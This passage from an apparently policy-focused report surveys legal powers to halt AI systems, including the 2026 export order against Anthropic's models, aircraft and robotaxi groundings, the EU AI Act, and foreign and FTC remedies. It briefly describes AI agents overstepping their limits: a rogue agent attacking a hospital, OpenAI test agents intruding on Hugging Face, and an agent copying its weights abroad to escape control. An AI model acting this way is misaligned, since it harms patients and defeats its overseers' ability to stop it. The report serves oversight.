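The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic refused. Axios' government source says officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's side says the company told the government about the June 9 release beforehand, heard no objection, and then got a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Either way, Anthropic kept the models running until the letter came. Even Zvi, who calls the case against Fable absurd, thinks Anthropic should have taken it down when asked and argued afterward.

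The government could also have asked for less. The reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards, but the order removed Mythos too, leaving companies without a tool they were using to find weaknesses in their own defenses. Mythos had a list of known customers, and Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had quickly cut off one of them, a telecommunications company, at the government's request a few weeks earlier.

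Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. The company complained instead that no statute set out a fair process or required technical evidence.

### The terms of the settlement

In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers got no protection either, although they had lost access to the models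 for 18 days without any say.

On June 26 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that it did so at the administration's request. Perez points out that this delay in wider release rested on voluntary agreements, and that the executive order on AI signed ten days before Lutnick's letter had expressly declined to authorize mandatory approval of new models. One person familiar with the matter nevertheless described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

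### Using the same order against a rogue agent

About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the shutdown, far less time than the FBI needed for its botnet operations. But the June order was an easy case for a halt order. The government feared that people would misuse Fable, and the model had not gone rogue. Anthropic controlled the servers that ran the model, answered the phone, and obeyed the letter in less than five hours.

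Export controls would be harder to use against the agent attacking the hospital, even if its model ran on the developer's servers. If the operator is an American firm with no foreign staff or customers, it's difficult to identify any export. Commerce would also have to explain how a malfunction in Ohio creates a risk of use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

A letter to the developer about its foreign users might still stop the agent by accident, just as Americans lost access to Fable. But a developer that could check nationality could comply fully with the same order and keep serving the American operator's agent. Developers now have a strong commercial reason to build such checks, and as more of them do, export orders will become less useful for stopping a model in the United States.

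The order would also have been poorly suited to OpenAI's test in July, because those agents were working inside the company, not for customers. A license requirement could have barred foreign employees from the project while their American colleagues kept the test running.

Export law would apply most clearly if an agent copied its model weights to a server abroad, because that would transfer the technology itself. But by then, a license requirement would bind a developer that no longer controlled the copy.

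## Aircraft and driverless cars: halting machines that need a permit

The Commerce Department had to treat access to Claude Fable 5 as an export because Anthropic didn't need permission to release the model. By contrast, a plane needs a federal certificate before it carries passengers, and a driverless taxi in California needs a state permit. A regulator that grants such permission can usually withdraw it immediately and hear arguments afterward.

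Most AI agents need no permit. An agent that drives a taxi needs one because it drives, but the small firm that started the agent on the rented server didn't need anyone's permission, so no regulator can stop the firm by revoking a permit.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia minutes after takeoff. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down if a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

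The FAA's power to ground planes comes from 49 U.S.C. 46105(c). If the agency believes that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action, it may issue an order without notice, but it must then begin a proceeding about the emergency. An airline can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but its planes stay on the ground unless the court suspends the order.

Regulators had much the same facts but acted on different days. China acted first, on March 11, and Europe's regulator and others followed a day later. The FAA waited until March 13, longer than any other major aviation authority, according to Perez. On March 12, its acting head had said that the agency's review gave no basis for a grounding. The FAA reversed its position after refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes were similar. Nobody had yet established the cause of the second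 crash, but the statute didn't require the FAA to wait for that.

The other regulators acted without that evidence. While the FAA waited for it, U.S. airlines kept flying passengers on the plane. The FAA had also certified the plane, which may have made it slower to doubt the design.

The order barred American airlines from flying the plane anywhere and everyone else from flying it in American airspace. Planes already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing", because an airliner, like a refinery, needs an orderly shutdown.

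The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, and issued a directive listing the work each plane needed before it could fly again. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and the FAA reviewed the design again. Perez points out that the grounding order set no date for the plane's return and didn't make it depend on the end of the accident investigation. The FAA had done the same in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and let airlines resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method.

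Perez thinks AI governance has no counterpart to this sequence of halt, repair, testing and return. The June order against Anthropic came fairly close, since Fable returned after the company trained a new classifier. But Commerce hadn't published a list of required fixes, whereas the FAA published one for the 737 MAX.

### California's suspension of Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her along the street.

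California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, one for carrying the public and one for testing. The local public broadcaster KQED reported that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop its driverless cars in San Francisco.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites two grounds in the state's rules for suspending Cruise's permit to carry the public. One covers companies that misrepresent safety information. The other applies when the department decides from the cars' performance that they "are not safe for the public's operation", as quoted by InsideEVs. In a separate order on the testing permit, the DMV wrote that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's attempt to pull over at their October 3 meeting.

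Cruise denied this and told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown officials the full video several times at that meeting. The California Highway Patrol backed the DMV's account. According to Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023), the DMV learned of the missing footage only when federal investigators mentioned it.

That helps explain why the DMV took 22 days to use its power to suspend immediately. It could act within hours once it had the facts, but it depended on Cruise for them. The law partly made up for this by letting the department suspend a permit over a misleading account, without having to show exactly what was wrong with the software.

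The suspension had no set length. It covered only cars without a human driver, so Cruise could have kept its cars on California's roads with safety drivers behind the wheel. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise instead stopped its driverless cars everywhere within days. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

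### The freeway ban on Waymo

The DMV imposed a much narrower halt on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

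On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The public learned of the ban on November 17. The department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

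The legal test doesn't require an injury. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on May 18. Waymo paused its freeway service nationwide that month, updated its software and resumed in late July.

California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Normally the state's DMV must give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts or suspends a permit. It can skip the notice if the cars pose an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or for several other reasons. It can also impose milder limits than a full suspension, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours, fewer types of road or a human in the car.

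The company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department's director or an employee the director appoints runs the hearing, so the first review isn't independent.

Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations before they can return to the freeways. The DMV has set no date. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Its cars still drive on city streets, and it still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

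A halt can also make the roads less safe. Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, moving passengers into ordinary cars puts some of them at greater risk. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence of how its cars behave around construction crews. The DMV stopped only the freeway trips, which kept most of the benefit while dealing with the known danger.

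### What a police officer may do at the roadside

An officer can get a misbehaving robotaxi stopped or moved, but can't suspend the company's permit. Since July 1, 2026, a company applying to carry passengers in ordinary-sized driverless cars has had to certify that its remote staff answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the officer directs, or let the officer move it.

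Some cars also have an override system that can be used at the scene. It must let police and firefighters immobilize or move the car themselves, and the company must train them to use it. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists access to override systems among the requirements, but the text of the rule requires it only for cars that have such a system.

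Emergency officials can also clear a whole area. They send the company an electronic message marking the area, and within two minutes the company must direct its cars to leave or stay away. A city has to arrange this beforehand, because a company has up to 30 business days to supply the information officials need to send these messages.

The officer can issue the company a "notice of noncompliance" for a traffic violation. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent because the car seemed dangerous. The rule sets no fine for the violation. The notice is mainly a way for the DMV to learn about a problem the company might not have reported.

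These arrangements are much simpler than those for police who bring down drones. The robotaxi company has to build the means of stopping the car and staff the phone, so the officer doesn't need to jam or hack anything. But thirty seconds is a long time on a freeway, which may be why the officer on Interstate 280 used a patrol car.

The hospital has no such number to call. Before the agent started, nobody had to certify that someone who could stop it would answer the phone.

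### Halting things without withdrawing a permit

Some safety regulators can stop a dangerous activity whether or not it needs a permit. Their powers vary mainly in whether an official can act alone.

| Power | Who orders the halt | What they must find | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | The FAA | An air-safety emergency that requires immediate action | No fixed limit |
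| California's driverless-car rules | The DMV | An imminent hazard, or one of several other grounds | Until the company shows that it has fixed the problem |
| Workplace safety, 29 U.S.C. 662 | A federal court, at the Secretary of Labor's request | A danger that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Up to five days if the court acts without notice to the employer; longer after notice |
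| Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7603 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), if a lawsuit would be too slow | An imminent and substantial danger to health, welfare or the environment | Up to 60 days, or longer if the EPA sues |
| European directive on major chemical accidents | National authorities | Seriously deficient safety measures | No fixed limit |

If an employer keeps a crew digging in a trench that is about to collapse, the workplace inspector has to wait for a judge to order a halt. But if the Secretary arbitrarily or capriciously refuses to go to court, the statute lets a worker in danger ask a judge to compel the Secretary to do so. Such a right is rare among halt powers, and the hospital has no way to compel the FBI or the cloud company to do anything.

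The EPA must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information before it issues its own order. The order takes effect at once. In May 2021 the EPA used this power to order the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix to stop operating for up to 60 days, after the plant had sprayed oil droplets onto nearby homes. To get a longer halt, the EPA has to sue, and a judge then examines the evidence.

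The European directive leaves officials less choice. They "shall prohibit" the use of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient, while the American statutes mostly say that officials "may" act. A duty makes it harder for officials to put off an unpopular halt, but it can also force a shutdown when a repair would be safer.

American regulators have no permit to withdraw for cars with human drivers, because carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal safety agency can instead require a recall if it finds a defect. In December 2023, two million Teslas were due for a recall over Autosteer, a feature that helps the driver steer. According to Perez, the recall consisted of a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. A developer could update a faulty agent in much the same way if the agent still ran on the developer's servers.

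### When a court says the halt was too broad

Officials who can halt an activity without a judge's approval may still have to defend the decision in court. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Department of the Interior imposed a six-month drilling moratorium that stopped work on 33 deepwater wells. Companies that supplied ships and services to the rigs sued in *Hornbeck v. Salazar* (2010).

The judge blocked the moratorium within a month. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had judged every deepwater rig by the one that failed. Several experts the department consulted had also said publicly that they never endorsed halting all the drilling.

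The department gave a longer explanation for its replacement moratorium. The judge held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction had forbidden the department to enforce the first moratorium and did not mention a new one.

Their quick win therefore gained the companies very little. The department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010, but the damage continued. An article Perez cites reports that deepwater drilling permits fell by about 71 percent.

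The FAA also grounded every 737 MAX because two had crashed, but its case was much stronger. All the planes had the same software and weakness, while the rigs had different equipment, crews and safety records. A regulator that halted every AI agent in the country because one had attacked a hospital would be in the Interior Department's position. It would have a better case for halting every agent that ran on the same model, but only if the fault was in the model. If the operator had given its agent reckless instructions or too many passwords, other companies' agents might be safe.

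### Whether powerful AI should need a permit

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. One of the better arguments for licensing is that it would let regulators stop a model quickly. A company with a permit has already identified itself to the regulator and agreed to conditions, and after a halt it has to prove that restarting is safe. Without permits, officials have to find the company, a statute and the evidence while the damage continues. In June, Commerce wouldn't have needed an awkward theory about exports if Anthropic had held a permit that the department could suspend.

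A permit system can also allow partial halts. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on streets. An AI regulator could similarly bar a model from using hacking tools, or require a person to approve its actions, while most customers kept using it.

The main argument against relying on permits is that suspending one binds only the company that holds it. An agent that has copied its model weights to other people's computers will keep running even if the developer's permit is suspended. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home may never have applied for a permit.

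It's also hard to decide who should need the permit. Licensing developers is feasible because only a few companies build the most capable models. But the hospital's trouble comes from an operator, and licensing every operator would be a huge task because almost anybody can start an agent. Suspending the developer's permit to stop one operator could cut off everyone else who uses the model.

Permits might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion either. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, so a permit to release models to the public wouldn't have covered them. California does require permits for testing driverless cars, and a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before it may test an ordinary-sized car without one. Similar rules for AI would slow research and favor large companies that can afford the paperwork. The regulator would also depend on what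 the company reports, as the DMV did with Cruise. Those reports could come late, since OpenAI didn't trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The Clean Air Act shows that Congress can create a fast halt power without licensing anyone, though supporters of permits are right that permits allow a fast halt. Perez proposes an emergency authority over the infrastructure that agents run on, which would let an official order a host to cut off a server. That would help the hospital more than a permit system for developers, because it would work no matter who built the model. Congress could also require large hosts to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. Enforcing that rule would require fines or court orders, while California can threaten a company's permit.

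## AI statutes and consumer law: who can already order a halt

A few countries let officials halt AI without requiring anyone to apply for a permit first. Perez looked for such powers in forty statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies that govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and the one American law among the seven is about labels on AI-generated content.

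### What the survey counted

Perez included an instrument if its main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. That rule leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the driving rules under which California restricted Waymo, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes.

Within those forty, a provision counts if it lets an official order an interruption, or requires a company to carry one out or make one possible. An order to end a legal violation also counts if the company might have to stop the service to comply. Cutting off a single user doesn't count, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

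Besides California's law, the seven are the European Union's AI Act, two South Korean acts, two Chinese regulations and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

The count of seven out of forty slightly understates the law's reach. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that deal with much the same problem, and ten others, such as the OECD's principles and Anthropic's safety policy, were never meant to be binding. Without those two groups, the count is seven out of seventeen.

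Of the seven laws, only the EU's act, the older Korean act and Vietnam's law are aimed at a system in operation. The other four can stop a service or one company's use of a system, which closes one of the system's connections to the world but may leave it running. Perez also lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. No AI law in force mentions the servers, the chips or the power supply, so none is written with the cloud host in mind.

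In their own policies, developers mostly promise to delay work on a model or withhold its release. OpenAI, for example, promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level in hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

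### The EU AI Act, article by article

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some stopping duties to companies and some powers to officials.

| Article | Who acts | When | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Before selling a high-risk system | Build in a way for a human overseer to stop it | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| 26(5) | Operator | It has reason to think a high-risk system poses a risk | Suspend use and report the risk | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
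| 79 | National authority | A risky system breaks the Act | Order a fix, a withdrawal or a recall | August 2, 2026 |
| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but is still dangerous | Order the company to remove the danger | August 2, 2026 |
| 83 | National authority | A company doesn't correct formal failures, such as missing documents | Restrict, prohibit or recall the system | August 2, 2026 |
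| 93 | European Commission | It finds a measure on a general-purpose model "necessary and appropriate" | Have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | August 2, 2026 |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied by now.

**Article 14** contains the "stop" button requirement. The developer must describe the oversight measures in the technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use. Pressing the button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", but the Act doesn't define a safe state. This omission is serious for agents because their programs can keep running after the model stops.

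Under **Article 26(5)**, an operator that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and tell both the developer and the national authority. An operator that ignores this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The threat of a fine would give the small firm in the hospital example a reason to answer its phone, but nobody else could shut the system down on its behalf.

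The duty might not cover that firm anyway. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose, such as hiring or policing. A small firm's bookkeeping agent meets neither condition, even if it later breaks into a hospital's computers.

**Articles 79 to 83** let national authorities intervene. Under Article 79, an authority that suspects a system endangers people evaluates it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the system. Article 80 covers systems that developers have wrongly classified as not high-risk, and Article 81 lets the Commission settle disputes between countries over a ban.

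These powers come from product safety law, where the usual remedy is to withdraw a dangerous product from sale. They can also apply to a running system, because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system that operators already have. An authority could set a deadline much shorter than 15 days, but it has to evaluate the system first, and an agent could finish its work in the meantime.

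Articles 79 and 82 also leave a gap. Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, which imposes few duties on systems that aren't high-risk. Article 82 applies even without a breach, but only to high-risk systems. The bookkeeping agent could therefore be endangering patients without falling under either article.

**Article 93** applies to general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission describes as models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Most agents are built on such models. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply with the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a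 request, but it doesn't have to.

The European Commission can evaluate a model to find out whether it is dangerous. According to a 2026 Commission implementing regulation, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The U.S. Commerce Department could demand less than this under export law when it acted against Anthropic in June.

Article 93 is the strongest standing power over a frontier model held by any government in Perez's survey, but it applies only to the European market. An order to withdraw a model from that market might not stop an American operator's agent that was attacking a hospital in Lyon. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, so the Commission probably couldn't have used Article 93 against the research prototype in OpenAI's July test.

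Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its risks to be unacceptable, including the risk that humans lose the ability to shut it down.

The Commission and the national authorities had held their powers for only about two months when Perez finished the current version of his survey in October, and he cites no case in which anyone had used those powers to halt an AI system.

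### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has had something close to a general halt power since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users of an AI service to activate an "emergency shutdown". The agency head can do this only "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Recipients of the order must comply unless they have good cause not to.

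Wrong drug orders would easily meet that test, and the agency wouldn't have to prove a crime or identify a foreign enemy. The power also applies to users, so it would cover the small firm that started the agent. Korea's health ministry could presumably act on a hospital's call without first persuading a technology regulator.

Perez is more skeptical and finds it hard to see how the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body to exercise it. A company might get conflicting orders from two ministries, or no order because each ministry expected the other to act. The worse problem is that the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate one that doesn't exist.

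Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, doesn't fix this. It requires companies to manage risks and respond to safety accidents. If an investigation finds that a company has breached these duties, the minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it if it disobeys. The act mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a clause on funding research into how to implement it.

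### Vietnam and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility for stopping an AI system more completely than any other national law Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary". An EU authority acting under Article 79 normally has to wait for the company to fail to act first, but the Vietnamese agency does not.

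The weakness is that an official who sees that an agent is about to cause a serious incident may have to wait until it happens. Oddly, the state may have more power to act early against systems that were already running when the law took effect. Those systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance, and during that time the state can suspend them if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm.

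China's rules mainly control information. Under the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. The Interim Measures are poorly suited to stopping an agent that deletes appointments, because it produces no forbidden content.

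A second set of Chinese rules took effect on July 15, 2026, for AI services that imitate human companionship. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and must keep the records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. Regulators can suspend the service and, if the provider refuses to make corrections, order it to stop.

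The Chinese powers all apply to services. Neither they nor the technical standard Chinese officials use to assess generative AI services requires a developer to be able to halt the model itself. The standard's only suspension rule blocks users who enter unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

### The British proposal to shut down data centers

Existing AI laws leave out data centers, but a group of British MPs proposed a power over them. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a cabinet minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center, or an AI system running in one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the clause, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent.

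The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised an important network or information system.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data center had caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

It wouldn't have mattered whether the AI system acted autonomously or under someone's direction, which avoids the disputes over intent that could complicate an American search warrant.

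The clause also covered practical matters that most halt laws omit. Data center operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failure to comply would have been a crime, and officials could then have closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves.

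The minister would have had to report each shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. A company could have asked the High Court to cancel the government's measures or award compensation, but the clause expressly gave that right only against the enforcement powers, such as closing the premises, and not against the original shutdown order. A company that obeyed at once might therefore have had a weaker claim than one that resisted.

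The definition of a deployed AI system was also narrow, covering only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organizations that provide essential services. A system being tested internally, as OpenAI's was in July, would probably not have qualified, however much damage it did.

In the Commons debate on June 16, Sobel argued that having data centers in Britain lets the government regulate them (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs never voted on his clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day, all of which failed, and his isn't among them. The bill then passed the Commons without his clause.

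In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the proposal, and the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC account relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

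The government's objection is a good argument against expecting one country to contain a dangerous model, but a weaker one against the power to shut down a particular data center. If an agent attacking British hospitals is running on a server in Slough, switching off the server stops that copy, whatever happens in California. The objection would be much stronger if most such agents ran abroad, and they may well.

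Ministers did want some new powers of their own. A week before the refusal, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains government proposals for "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister order an organization that provides essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if it created a national security risk. The minister would normally have to consult the organization and the supplier first and allow a reasonable time to comply.

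Such an order would go to the customer, much as an American emergency directive goes to the federal agency that uses a product. It could require a hospital to disconnect an AI system it had bought. It seems much less suited to stopping an agent that attacks the hospital from outside, because the hospital isn't using that agent.

### Reporting duties without halt powers in the United States

California's AI Transparency Act is the only American law among Perez's seven laws. It requires some AI-generated content to carry a hidden disclosure of its origin. If a developer learns that a company licensed to use its system has removed the ability to add that disclosure, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the company must stop using the system. State and local government lawyers can sue to enforce these duties, but the act doesn't give them the power to stop a system because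 it attacks a hospital.

The state's better-known AI law, SB 53, by contrast, deals with catastrophic risks but requires only paperwork, such as the critical safety incident reports that came up after the Hugging Face intrusion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same approach. Officials in both states can seek penalties from a developer that fails to report an incident, but neither law lets them order the developer to switch the model off, even if a report describes a model that is evading its developer's controls.

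Reports could still help another authority act. An official who reads one might call the FBI or a cloud company, and a prosecutor could use it to show that a developer knew about a danger. But each of them would need legal authority to act from a source other than the report.

California came close to requiring more in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and any copies under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Even SB 1047 wouldn't have let an official order a shutdown directly, but the bill now before the House of Representatives would.

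Twelve states have passed 13 laws on companion chatbots. These laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the company to end the conversation. A California bill that didn't pass would have paused a chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

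At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order doesn't specify who may halt a model if the government finds something alarming during that period.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, includes no steps for stopping a system. It recommends that each company set up four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests that it may make sense to turn these recommendations into law over time.

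### Deleting a model under consumer law

Ordinary consumer law gives the government an indirect way to stop an AI company. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by most businesses, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to stop them. Perez's survey leaves this law out because it wasn't written to govern AI.

The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, shows how far such an order can go. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology, which it offered to business customers.

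The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the face data, and to destroy within 90 days any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' biometric information. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The idea is that a company shouldn't keep a product it built from data it obtained by deception.

In 2023 the FTC went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Under the settlement, Rite Aid had to delete its models and couldn't use face recognition for security in its stores for five years. That is close to a halt order, and the FTC based it on what the system did to people as well as on how the company had handled data.

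Deleting a model is more drastic than suspending it, because a suspended model can be repaired and returned to service, as Boeing's 737 MAX was. A deletion order is also very slow to obtain. The FTC announced its case against Everalbum in January 2021, over conduct from 2017 to 2019, and the order became final that May. Like a permit suspension, a deletion order doesn't reach copies outside the company's control.

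For a faster halt, the FTC can go to federal court under 15 U.S.C. 53(b) when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. A judge can order the company to stop while the case continues if the FTC persuades the judge that it is likely to win and that a halt is in the public interest.

Winning a case about a rogue agent could be difficult. Everalbum broke promises to its users, which is a classic deception case, but an agent's developer may have promised the hospital's patients nothing. The FTC would then have to argue that the developer acted unfairly, which requires a substantial injury to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Patients who receive the wrong drugs surely meet the first two conditions. The company would contest the third by pointing to the benefits of the model's other uses, so the FTC would do better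 to challenge one careless practice, such as testing hacking agents without proper isolation, than the model as a whole.

The order would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to set up a reasonable data-security program, because the order didn't identify any particular act to stop. An order to end a named test would probably be specific enough, but an order to "operate agents safely" probably wouldn't be.

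The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

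An FTC subpoena makes a company hand over information but doesn't halt its system. Still, an investigation can influence a company long before any order, and it gives the FTC evidence it would need to ask a judge for a halt. Few other federal agencies can compel AI companies to explain their safety incidents, so the FTC may be better informed than officials whose powers are better suited to stopping a system.

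### Asking a court to block frontier development

State consumer law also lets private parties sue. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

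California's Unfair Competition Law is a natural choice for such a suit. It forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a judge can issue whatever injunction is necessary to prevent one. Plaintiffs can sue under it without a statute about AI or an official's agreement.

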